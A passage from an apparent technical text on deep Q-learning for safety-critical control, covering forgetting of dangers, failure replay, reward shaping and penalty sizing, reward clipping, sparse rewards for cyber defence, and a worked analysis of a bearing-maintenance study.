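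Their first test was a maze with a narrow gap between two cliffs, where a step up or down was fatal. Agents received 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling. The researchers trained five agents with a fixed schedule for reducing random exploration and five with an adaptive schedule, which reduced it only when the average reward improved. Both groups earned similar rewards. The variance in Q-values around the gap stayed high under the adaptive schedule, but under the fixed schedule it rose and then faded, so the Q-values no longer marked the gap as dangerous.

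In a highway simulator, the fixed-schedule agents lost this knowledge in all four dangerous traffic situations the researchers had prepared, while their rewards kept improving. The adaptive agents lost it in only one. An agent that has lost this knowledge may drive well until another car pushes it into an unusual position, where its Q-value for braking is little or no higher than its Q-value for accelerating.

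The cause is less clear than the pattern. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the adaptive agents had more useful variety in their experience. In the maze, however, both groups visited the gap about 6,000 times, and the agents that forgot had tried the fatal moves more often. This is evidence against the simple explanation that more bad examples lead to better memory. The study was also small, and the researchers acknowledge that high variance can reflect uncertainty rather than danger.

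### Keeping every failure in memory

Storing all failures permanently takes little memory. Fifty pump failures with 20 transitions each take up 1,000 places in a buffer of a million. The parking results suggest that old examples preserve old skills as long as they make up a good share of the training data. But at 1,000 in a million, only about 3% of random batches of 32 would contain any part of a failure, so the program would have to draw failures more often than random sampling does.

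Replaying rare failures more often distorts the learned values when outcomes are random. Suppose overloading a pump destroys it once in 100 attempts, with a penalty of 1,000 units. The average penalty is 10 units per attempt. If the program replays destroyed and undamaged pumps equally often, the network learns a penalty of 500. Engineers can correct this by giving each replayed failure less weight, but to set that weight they must also keep or count the overloads that did no harm. Heavy oversampling also moves training further off-policy, which made soft divergence more common in the 2018 Atari experiments.

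Lipton and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea on their toy problems by replaying catastrophic states more often, but it did no better than an ordinary DQN. One likely reason is that a record of the crash itself contains little information about the decision that made it unavoidable, which in Cart-Pole could come many moves earlier. The fear model's danger buffer includes the states leading up to each crash and labels them all as dangerous, so this information does not have to propagate back through a chain of Q-values.

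Even a well-designed memory covers only the failures that have happened. A controller may learn nothing about a leaking seal from fifty bearing failures, and an old record may mislead it after engineers replace the part that failed.

Engineers can also stop training before putting the controller into service. A network whose weights no longer change cannot forget, but it also cannot adapt as the machine wears. Engineers still have to choose which version to freeze. In the maze, they could not have told from the reward which agents had forgotten the cliffs, so they would also need to inspect the Q-values in states close to known failures.

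## How the choice of reward changes what is learned

A DQN agent learns to maximize the reward it receives, so a mistake in the reward function becomes a mistake in the policy. Designers often change the function to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. Rewards for intermediate steps let the agent learn without a long search for its first success, and they reduce the number of steps over which value estimates must propagate backward. The gradual penalty in the cart experiments by Lange and colleagues was one example of shaping. Shaping can go wrong because the agent maximizes its total reward, and it may find a way to collect the intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task.

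### Paying for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and was not penalized on the rest.

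Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The move into the goal has a reward of 100, and every other move has a reward of −1. Suppose a designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the earlier forward moves. One step forward and one step back now give a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this forever and collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

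With discounting, whether the loop is worth more than reaching the goal depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, moving back and forth forever is worth about 51 from the first position, and riding to the goal is worth about 103. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the goal about 106. Raising γ so that distant failures count may therefore make a harmless flaw in the shaping reward harmful. A pump controller could fall into a similar loop if it received a bonus whenever vibration fell but no penalty when vibration rose.

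### Shaping that preserves the best policy

The remedy in Klassen's example is to charge 3 for each backward move. The round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

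F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first state and the last appears twice in the sum with opposite signs, so these potentials cancel. The first state's term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy because the agent has not yet acted. In an endless task, the last state's term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to 0. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

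The condition on final states is easy to miss. Suppose a pump's potential is 50 whenever it runs at full power, including in the state where it breaks and the episode ends. A breakdown after 10 steps adds 0.99¹⁰ × 50, or about 45, to the return, while one after 200 steps adds less than 7, so the agent gains from breaking the pump early. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that designers must impose this condition explicitly when a program learns the potential from data.

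Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Other bonuses can work under further assumptions. Novelty bonuses and the intrinsic-fear penalty generally do not have the required form, so the fear penalty needed its own bound on lost reward.

The ideal potential for a state is the value of the best action there. Every best action then has a shaped Q-value of 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the agent can choose correctly by looking at a single step. A designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can help. In one of the 1999 grid-world experiments, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The estimated number of moves left was therefore the distance to the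 goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was minus that number.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for an agent with a table, this kind of shaping does the same job as a choice of starting values. One agent starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. Another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the original reward. On its first update, the shaped agent has the TD error

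r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The unshaped agent has the TD error

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ and can move outside the maximum. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at this and every later update. They always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so a greedy or ε-greedy agent chooses actions in the same way with either table.

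A potential is thus a first guess at the values, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that starting values below the true ones can make the search for a goal take exponentially long. In an environment without random outcomes, high starting values keep the time polynomial. In the combination lock, a designer could set the potential to 1 in every state except the end. Each ordinary step would then reduce the reward by 1 − γ, or 0.01 with γ = 0.99. Trying an action would lower its Q-value below that of an untried one, so the agent would work through the alternatives systematically.

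A neural network may not preserve this advantage, because lowering its estimate for one action can also lower its estimates for similar actions that the agent has never tried. Bahrpeyma also cautions against assuming the equivalence holds for neural networks.

### Why the same optimum can be harder to reach

The theorem describes the best policy, which a DQN may never find. Bahrpeyma distinguishes "objective safety" (shaping preserves the intended optimum) from "optimisation stability" (training remains stable while the reward changes). Potential-based shaping provides objective safety but does not establish optimisation stability. A learned shaping signal can also become inaccurate as the policy visits new states.

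A 300-state combination lock shows the difference even with a fixed potential. Let γ = 0.99 and let each state's potential be its position in the row, with 0 at the end. In the first state, the right action immediately earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 and the wrong one earns −0.01, so the agent quickly learns to prefer the right action. As training continues, however, each Q-value should approach its original value minus the state's potential, which returns the gap between the first state's two actions to 0.0005. Potential-based shaping cannot enlarge the final gap between actions in any state, because it subtracts the same number from each action's Q-value.

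The network also has to represent a much wider range of values, because the correct Q-values now run from about −1 to −300 instead of lying between 0 and 1. Even the final successful move gives a reward of 1 − 300 = −299, because the potential drops to 0 at the end. A table could store these values without difficulty, but a network fitting values near −300 may never resolve a difference of 0.0005 elsewhere. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which merely adding a constant to the potential changed how well deep networks learned.

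If potentials change during training, shaping rewards in the replay buffer can also end up mixing old and new values. Suppose a program raises the potential of every state from 10 to 12 but updates only the Φ(s′) part of each stored shaping reward. Each stored move then has a shaping reward of 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 1.88. The terms no longer cancel, so the agent is again rewarded for going in circles.

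The program can instead recompute both parts with the current potential. Each version of the problem is then valid, but the network must learn a new one after every revision. Keeping the original rewards preserves the sum along the original path, but a random batch mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these choices. One suggested compromise is to revise the potential only at intervals and empty the buffer each time, but in a safety-critical system this would also delete the records of past accidents.

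### How large a penalty must be

Designers also have to decide how much a disaster should cost. Suppose a risky shortcut gains 5 points per run and causes a crash once in 1,000 runs. A crash penalty of P lowers the average return by P/1,000, so P must exceed 5,000 to deter an agent that maximizes the average. A penalty of 5,000 also gives the return a standard deviation of

5,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 158

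This noise is more than 30 times the size of the gain. A larger penalty makes the shortcut worse on average but also increases the noise. The table shows how many runs it takes for the shortcut's average to fall two standard errors below zero, which is the value of the safe route.

| Crash penalty | Average value of shortcut | Standard deviation | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 158 | no number is enough |
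| 6,000 | −1 | 190 | about 144,000 |
| 10,000 | −5 | 316 | about 16,000 |
| 100,000 | −95 | 3,161 | about 4,400 |

However large the penalty, at least about 4,000 runs are needed, and these would contain four crashes on average. Raising the penalty increases how much can be learned from each crash, but the data must still include crashes.

An agent that updates its estimate after every run has a related problem. Suppose the penalty is 10,000, the learning rate is 0.1, and the estimate for the shortcut is 5. A crash lowers it to −995. Each later run without a crash moves the estimate a tenth of the way back to 5, so it is positive again after 51 such runs. Crashes happen only once every 1,000 runs on average, so the estimate would be positive most of the time, although the shortcut loses 5 points on average. A lower learning rate averages over more runs but makes the agent slower to react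 to each crash.

Discounting raises the required penalty further. If the crash comes 100 steps after the decision and γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed about 13,700 instead of 5,000.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a general penalty for undiscounted tasks that end either safely or unsafely. If the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, a penalty larger than

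(r_max − r_min) × D / C

makes the best policy one that minimizes the chance of an unsafe end, provided the penalty is also worse than any ordinary reward. D is the longest expected time to an end under any policy that is certain to reach one, so the first two factors together limit how much reward a policy could gain by taking risks. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe end, and it is small when two policies differ only slightly in risk. In the shortcut example, the possible gain is 5 and the difference in risk is 0.001, which gives 5/0.001 = 5,000 again.

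Calculating C and D exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the practical version sets the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far and assumes C is 1. That assumption is correct when actions have predictable results, but for the shortcut the penalty could start a thousand times too low. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow each time the agent enters an unsafe state by accident, so the agent would again be learning from accidents. They also tested fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Larger penalties slowed learning, and penalties that were too small produced unsafe policies.

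For discounted tasks, the amount of warning matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares an action that leads to an unsafe state within at most h steps with one that keeps the system safe forever. If the agent pays a penalty c at every step after reaching an unsafe state, the safe action has the higher value when

c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^h − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty c must exceed 1.7 for h = 100 and 151 for h = 500. The equivalent single penalties at the moment of failure are about 170 and 15,000. The comparison assumes that an unsafe action always leads to failure, so it does not cover an action that causes a crash one time in a thousand.

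### What clipping removes

Large penalties also make a network harder to train. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that with a squared loss, doubling the targets can quadruple the updates to the network's lower layers. An unusually large update can move the weights into a region where the errors are high everywhere.

Mnih and colleagues avoided such updates in the original DQN by clipping gains to +1 and losses to −1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the agent then maximizes how often it is rewarded rather than how much. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, eating a ghost worth 1,600 points gives the agent a reward of 1.

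If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 10 for scratching a machine and a penalty of 10,000 for crashing it both become −1. A policy that wrecks the machine once then looks better than one that scratches it twice. A risky shortcut that gains 1 per run but causes a crash once in a thousand runs has an average value of 0.999 per run, so the agent takes it. Raising the crash penalty to a million would not change this, because it would still be clipped to −1.

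Engineers can preserve the proportions between rewards by dividing them all by 10,000 before training. The crash then gives a reward of -1, which clipping does not change. But the shortcut's gain shrinks to 0.0005, and such a small difference contributes almost nothing to the loss, as in the first state of the long lock.

Later methods make clipping unnecessary. Pop-Art, introduced by van Hasselt and colleagues, tracks the mean and spread of the targets and trains the network on a normalized version. Whenever these change, it adjusts the last layer so that the unnormalized predictions stay the same. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested it on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, an agent based on policy gradients. Without clipping, IMPALA's median score fell from nearly 60% of the human level to almost zero. With Pop-Art, the median was 110% with clipping and 101% without.

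Another method, target compression, trains the network on squashed returns. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it performed better than Pop-Art and became the dominant choice for Atari agents that use unclipped rewards, including Agent57. However, it can make an agent underestimate rare disasters. Suppose the program replaces each return x with √(|x| + 1) − 1 and keeps its sign, a simplified form of the usual function. A gain of 5 becomes 1.4 and a loss of 10,000 becomes −99. The average squashed return of the shortcut is about 1.3, so the agent prefers it to a safe route worth 0, although the true average is −5. This happens because the network averages outcomes after squashing them. Squashing does no harm when each action has a predictable result.

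### Five rewards for defending a computer network

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares sparse and dense rewards for agents trained to protect simulated computer networks from an attacker who spreads from machine to machine. Such agents normally train on dense rewards that penalise both lost machines and defensive actions.

The first simulator, Yawning Titan, had between 2 and 50 machines in a line. The attacker entered at a fixed point, attacked 90% of the time and never failed. At each step, the defender could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. Bates and colleagues tried five rewards:

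| Reward | Payment at each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machines |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every machine |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each machine the attacker holds |
| Complex dense negative | The same, minus 0.5 for a restoration, 0.25 for a decoy or 0.1 for doing nothing |

Bates and colleagues could not compare agents by their training rewards, because the rewards use different scales. A training reward could also miss an attack if the attacker took a machine and the defender restored it within the same step, because the state at the end of the step would not show the attack. They therefore counted the machines the attacker held in the middle of each step and at its end, and used the higher number as the score.

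They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and order of moves, then tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The defender moved first, second or in an order that varied. The table shows results with decoys available, averaged over all network sizes and move orders. Lower values are better in every column.

| Reward | Machines lost, PPO | Machines lost, DQN | Worst 5%, DQN | Variation over time, DQN | Spread between runs, DQN |
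|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 1.48 | 2.38 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 5.98 | 7.16 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 3.80 | 4.22 | 5.83 | 0.46 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 5.44 | 5.91 | 4.17 | 0.43 |

The fifth column shows, in thousandths, how much an agent's training reward fluctuated around its general trend. By this measure, DQN training was roughly six to eight times steadier with the two successful sparse rewards than with the dense ones. Some of the difference may come from the larger numbers in the dense rewards, because the formula uses the training reward itself. The last column uses rescaled rewards and shows almost no difference between the successful sparse rewards and the dense ones. Training was steadiest with the sparse negative reward, but those agents lost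 the most machines.

The advantage of the sparse positive-negative reward grew with the number of machines in the network. With 50 machines, DQN agents lost 2.68 on average under the sparse reward, 11.14 under the dense negative one and 20.63 under the complex one. With two machines, the dense rewards were slightly ahead, at 0.69 compared with 0.71 and 0.72.

When the order of moves varied, so that the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, DQN agents did much better with sparse rewards than with the dense negative reward. They lost 1.42 machines with the sparse positive reward and 1.23 with the sparse positive-negative reward, compared with 9.30 with the dense negative reward. When the defender always moved first, the dense negative reward had the lowest average loss, 0.77 machines, followed by the sparse positive-negative reward at 1.25. Bates and colleagues consider the varying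 order more realistic because real attackers don't take turns.

The plain dense reward failed even though it penalised the agent for each lost machine at the end of a step, which is close to what the score measured. The size of its Q-values may be part of the explanation. With 50 machines and γ = 0.99, they can fall to −5,000, while those for the sparse rewards stay between −100 and 100. Bates and colleagues did not test this explanation for DQN, but their PPO experiments showed a related effect. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, yet it initially changed performance significantly. The value estimates and the policy shared a limit on the size of updates, and large value errors had used it up. Using separate networks for the two, with some further tuning, removed most of the difference.

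The sign of the rewards did not explain the results either. In a PPO test with ten machines, giving a reward of 0 for a safe network and −1 otherwise worked about as well as giving 1 and 0. A positive version of the dense reward did about as badly as the negative one.

### When the average hides the worst case

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is more realistic. It has 13 machines in three connected parts, 145 possible actions and an attacker heading for an important operational server. The sparse positive reward paid 1 while the attacker held no machines and had not left the ordinary users' part of the network. The sparse negative reward charged 1 when the attacker disrupted the server. Bates and colleagues compared these two and their combination with the simulator's standard dense reward, again with 25 runs each. The DQN results were much closer:

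| Reward | Machines lost | Worst 5% | Variation over time | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.48 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Sparse negative | 2.75 | 3.65 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.51 | 2.85 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Standard dense | 1.57 | 2.32 | 1.30 | 0.43 |

The sparse positive reward had the best average, but its 95% confidence interval slightly overlapped that of the dense reward. The dense reward did better in the worst 5% of cases. The pattern was the same with PPO, where lower figures are better: the sparse positive reward had an average of 1.29 and a worst-case figure of 3.11, compared with 1.41 and 2.02 for the dense reward.

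The agents' behaviour differed in ways the average does not show. The attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against agents with the sparse positive reward, 2.56 times against agents with the positive-negative reward, and 0.03 times against agents with the standard reward, which deducts 10 for this event. The sparse positive agents were much better at confining the attacker to ordinary users' machines, and they used the disruptive restore action less often, 66 times per episode instead of 86.

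Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix the weakness at the server. They also argue that the agents trained with the dense reward protected the server unrealistically, by letting the attacker remain on nearby machines. But the paper's score counts every machine equally. An operator who could tolerate infected office computers but not a disrupted server would have reason to choose the standard reward.

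### When sparse rewards work

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for cyber defence when the reward matches the actual goal and the agent encounters it often during training. The agent encounters their sparse positive reward often because each episode starts with the network safe or nearly safe. It can earn a reward almost immediately and then learns to keep earning it. In the combination lock, by contrast, the only reward lies at the far end.

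The sparse negative reward fails the second condition in a different way, because the attacker takes over the network less often as the defender improves, which leaves the agent with less information about how to improve further. A pump controller that receives a penalty only when the pump breaks would have the same problem. A reward of 1 for every hour in which all readings stay in a healthy range would be closer to the successful design, although readings can look healthy while hidden wear accumulates.

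The study does not show that sparse rewards are better in general. Bates and colleagues say that other safety-critical tasks may not begin near their goal. The cart with the hanging pole, for example, starts far from its goal, and the gradual penalty made learning more reliable there. The researchers also did not test potential-based shaping.

Evidence from driving supports the concern about hand-made rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple checks for reward functions and found flaws in nearly all the published ones they examined. Engineers can catch some errors by arithmetic before any training. For example, a car might earn 1 point per kilometre and lose 1,000 in a crash. Without discounting, driving then scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes almost once every 1,000 kilometres, a rate no one would accept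 on a public road.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run. The potential-based rewards hardly sped up learning, but the results depended much less on how the designers scaled the rewards. Most successful robotics projects have nevertheless used ordinary shaping, which is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

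## A worked case: the maintenance agent that let every bearing fail

Calculating which policy a reward function scores highest can also help explain what an agent has already learned. In *Planning or Learning* (September 2026), Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat of Hitachi America compared learned and planned maintenance. Their DQN usually let every machine part in its care fail. They suggest that discounting made the agent give too little weight to distant failures. Their cost formula suggests another explanation, because letting everything fail was the cheapest policy at most of the penalties they tested.

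### Six bearings and one repair crew

The study simulates six bearings that run side by side and wear out independently. Their lifetimes, taken from recordings of real bearings, are 515, 797, 871, 911, 1,637 and 2,803 steps. Each step is 10 seconds, so the bearings last between 86 minutes and almost eight hours. The laboratory overloaded the real bearings to make them fail within hours, as *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) explains.

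At each step, a single crew can wait or repair one bearing. A repaired bearing is as good as new and goes through the same recorded life again. A failed bearing stays out of service until the episode ends after 8,000 steps. The cost of an episode is

cost = sum over all steps of [ N_run + 25m + P × N_fail ]

At each step, N_run is the number of bearings running, m is 1 if the crew makes a repair and 0 otherwise, and N_fail is the number of bearings that fail. P is the failure penalty. Lee and colleagues tried penalties of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

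The DQN and PPO agents trained with γ = 0.99, with three runs per setting. As input, they received the exact fraction of life each bearing had left. The DQN trained for 1,500 episodes, or nearly four years of simulated operation.

The researchers compared the agents with a planner and a simple threshold rule. The planner searches for the cheapest sequence of actions over the next 20 steps, carries out the first action, then plans again. It treats any failure as infinitely expensive, so the penalty has no effect on its choices. The threshold rule repairs a bearing once it has less than 25% of its life left.

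Neither the planner nor the rule allowed any failures. The planner's cost was 49,176 at every penalty, and the rule's was 231,336. The agents' results depended on the penalty:

| Failure penalty | DQN cost | DQN failures | PPO cost | PPO failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 | 6.0 | 15,918 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 10,534 | 6.0 | 32,973 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 13,534 | 6.0 | 25,330 | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 6.0 | 47,427 | 2.6 |
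| 10,000 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 54,780 | 1.2 |

In a second version, repaired bearings had random new lifetimes. DQN again let all six bearings fail at penalties up to 5,000, and let an average of 5.2 fail at 10,000.

The rule's cost looks wrong. Running six bearings for 8,000 steps costs 48,000. Each repair adds 24, because it costs 25 but saves the running cost of 1 for that step. The planner's cost corresponds to 49 repairs, one more than the minimum, while the rule's corresponds to 7,639, almost one per step. The rule as described would need about 65 repairs and cost about 49,560, less than 1% more than the planner's cost.

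The planner needed about 90 minutes of computing per episode, compared with 9 seconds for the trained DQN. The planner still took less than a second per decision, which is fast enough when each step lasts 10 seconds.

### Larger penalties, a mask and a higher discount factor

Lee and colleagues tried to make the agents more careful by multiplying the failure penalty by 10 during training, but still evaluated them with the original penalty. Separately, they added an action mask that forbade waiting whenever a working bearing had less than 25% of its life left. They also trained DQN with γ = 0.999. The table shows the average number of failures per episode.

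| Failure penalty | DQN, penalty × 10 | DQN, mask | DQN, γ = 0.999 | PPO, penalty × 10 | PPO, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Only PPO with the mask avoided all bearing failures, and only when the penalty was 5,000. With random new lifetimes, the same combination had 1.8 failures.

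The mask saved one bearing but raised DQN's cost at a penalty of 100 from 8,134 to 33,703. The crew probably repaired the longest-lived bearing 853 times while the other five failed, since the cost formula then gives exactly 33,703. The mask forced a repair whenever a bearing was in its last quarter of life, but it let the agent choose which bearing to repair. At least one of the other five was in its last quarter of life on 850 steps, and on each of these the agent could satisfy the mask by repairing the bearing that least needed it. After those five had failed, the surviving bearing would have triggered the mask three more times, bringing the total to 853.

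### When failure is the cheapest policy

The following calculations apply the study's cost formula to its published lifetimes. A bearing that fails stops adding running costs. If the crew never makes a repair, the six bearings run for 7,534 steps in total, and the episode costs

7,534 + 6P

This formula matches DQN's reported cost exactly at the four lower penalties. It equals the planner's cost of 49,176 when P is about 6,940. Below that value, six failed bearings cost less under the formula than six working ones.

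The break-even value of P differs between bearings. The longest-lived bearing needs two repairs to keep running to the end, which is worthwhile only if P exceeds 5,245. The shortest-lived needs 15 repairs, which raises the threshold to 7,845. At penalties up to 5,000, the cheapest possible policy is therefore never to repair, and DQN found it in every run. Only at 10,000 was its policy clearly worse than the planner's, costing about 17,700 more.

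The formula includes the cost of running a bearing but not the value of the work it does. An operator who applied it literally would save money by scrapping all the machines on the first day. *Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) describes the more usual maintenance model, in which the operator has to replace a failed component and pay an extra failure cost, so the running costs continue after a failure. If the bearing study had used this model, waiting for each failure would have meant about 48 failures per episode. Even a penalty of 100 per failure would have added about 4,800 to the cost, and preventing failures would have been the cheaper policy.

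A DQN can learn when to replace a worn part if neglecting it is expensive from the start. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a simulated bus fleet in which running costs rise with an engine's mileage until the operator replaces it. For fleets of one to five engines, DQN came within 1% of the exact optimum. With one engine, its return was −54.8, compared with −93.3 for never replacing the engine.

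### Does discounting hide the failures?

Lee and colleagues suggest that DQN ignored the failures because they lay far beyond its effective horizon of about 100 steps. They call this a plausible heuristic explanation and say other factors, including the exploration schedule, may have contributed.

The problem with this explanation is that the agent doesn't have to act far in advance. In the earlier oil-change example, discounting hid the failure because the decision came 500 hours before it. But a bearing repair works until the last moment, and the agent can see how much life the bearing has left. It can ignore a failure 2,000 steps away and still respond when the failure is close and its penalty counts almost in full. The planner prevents every failure by looking only 20 steps ahead.

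Suppose a bearing is about to fail and γ = 0.99. Letting it fail costs P. Repairing it costs 25 now and at most 1/(1−0.99) = 100 in later running costs, however long it lasts. Later repairs are so far off that they add almost nothing, so the total is about 125. If P = 500, repairing is cheaper, and the agent doesn't need precise timing. Even a single repair lowers the total discounted cost if it's made at any point in about the last 270 steps of a bearing's life.

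The same calculation shows what a higher discount factor does:

| Discount factor | Cost of keeping a bearing running | Penalties tested that exceed this cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 125 | 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 |
| 0.999 | about 1,025, plus later repairs | 5,000 and 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,245 to 7,845 | 10,000 |

Raising γ makes a repair less worthwhile because later running costs count for more. Discounting can explain the failures at a penalty of 100, where a repair costs slightly more than it saves. At penalties of 500 and above, an agent that correctly maximized its discounted reward would have repaired the bearings.

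Lee and colleagues cite *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management* (Yang, Yang and Shen, 2025) as independent evidence of a mismatch between discounting and long-term goals. In that study, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the total reward from 10.5 to 15.7, but training became unstable at γ = 1. An average-reward method performed 15% better than ordinary training with γ = 0.99. However, a wireless network keeps earning rewards for good service, and it cannot avoid future penalties by breaking down.

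Average-reward learning, which Lee and colleagues also list as a promising remedy for the bearing problem, would make the problem worse with their cost formula. Over an unlimited run, six working bearings cost about 6 per step on average and six failed ones cost nothing, because one-time penalties don't affect the average.

### Choosing the final policy by undiscounted cost

The way the researchers chose the final policies might explain the result if discounting does not. They saved a copy of the network, or checkpoint, every 200 episodes, tested each one without random actions, and kept the one with the lowest average cost. This cost was undiscounted, so at penalties up to 5,000 no checkpoint could beat one that never made repairs. An agent might have learned to repair bearings, as its discounted rewards favoured, and the researchers might still have chosen an earlier or later checkpoint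 that let them fail.

Such differences between training and evaluation are common. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers usually report undiscounted scores, although most agents optimize discounted ones. Castro recommends stating the discount factors used for training and evaluation.

The experiments with amplified penalties offer indirect evidence that checkpoint selection mattered. An agent with a penalty of 1,000 multiplied by 10 trains on the same rewards as one with an ordinary penalty of 10,000. If the researchers applied the original penalty when they selected checkpoints, as their description implies, selection is the only difference between the two. The PPO results can be paired in this way:

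| Penalty during training | Penalty when selecting the checkpoint | PPO failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 |

In the first pair, the difference between the reported costs is exactly the extra penalty for the same failures, so the selected policies were probably identical. In the other pairs, selecting with the lower penalty gave policies with more failures. DQN trained with a penalty of 10,000 followed the same pattern, with 6.0 failures when the selection penalty was 1,000 and 5.7 when it was 10,000.

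Checkpoint selection cannot explain why DQN did so badly at a penalty of 10,000. At that penalty, repairs also lower the undiscounted cost, so the selection should have picked any checkpoint that had learned to make them.

### Random repairs that prevented failures

Exploration may explain the result at 10,000. Late in training, the DQN chose randomly among seven actions on 5% of steps, so even if it otherwise always waited, it would repair each bearing about once every 140 steps. Earlier, when every action was random, it repaired each bearing about once every seven steps.

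The longest-lived bearing would therefore almost never fail during training. At the final exploration rate, its chance of running for 2,803 steps without a random repair is about two in a billion. The agent would see that repairing this bearing costs 25 but would almost never see what happens without repairs. Each bearing has its own inputs to the network, so the agent might not apply what it learned from one bearing's failure to another. The bearing fails in the final test, when the agent no longer takes random actions.

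The shortest-lived bearing has about a 2.5% chance of running from new to failure without a random repair. It has many such chances in 8,000 steps, so it would fail in about three-quarters of episodes. This fits DQN's results at a penalty of 10,000, where the reported average and spread match two runs that lost all six bearings and one that saved only the shortest-lived bearing, with 20 repairs. Saving that bearing reduces the undiscounted cost the least, but its failure is the one the agent would have encountered most often.

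Two of the three runs apparently failed to learn even this. The replay buffer held 50,000 transitions, or about six episodes, so it would have contained only about five failures of the shortest-lived bearing. A random batch of 64 would include one of them less than 1% of the time.

*Autonomous Maintenance in IoT Networks via AoI-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stamatakis, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) describes the same exploration problem in a simulated network of four sensors. Frequent random maintenance kept restoring the network, so the DQN rarely experienced long faults. When exploratory actions favoured waiting, the agent learned good policies in fewer episodes, but its results varied more.

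### Separating the causes

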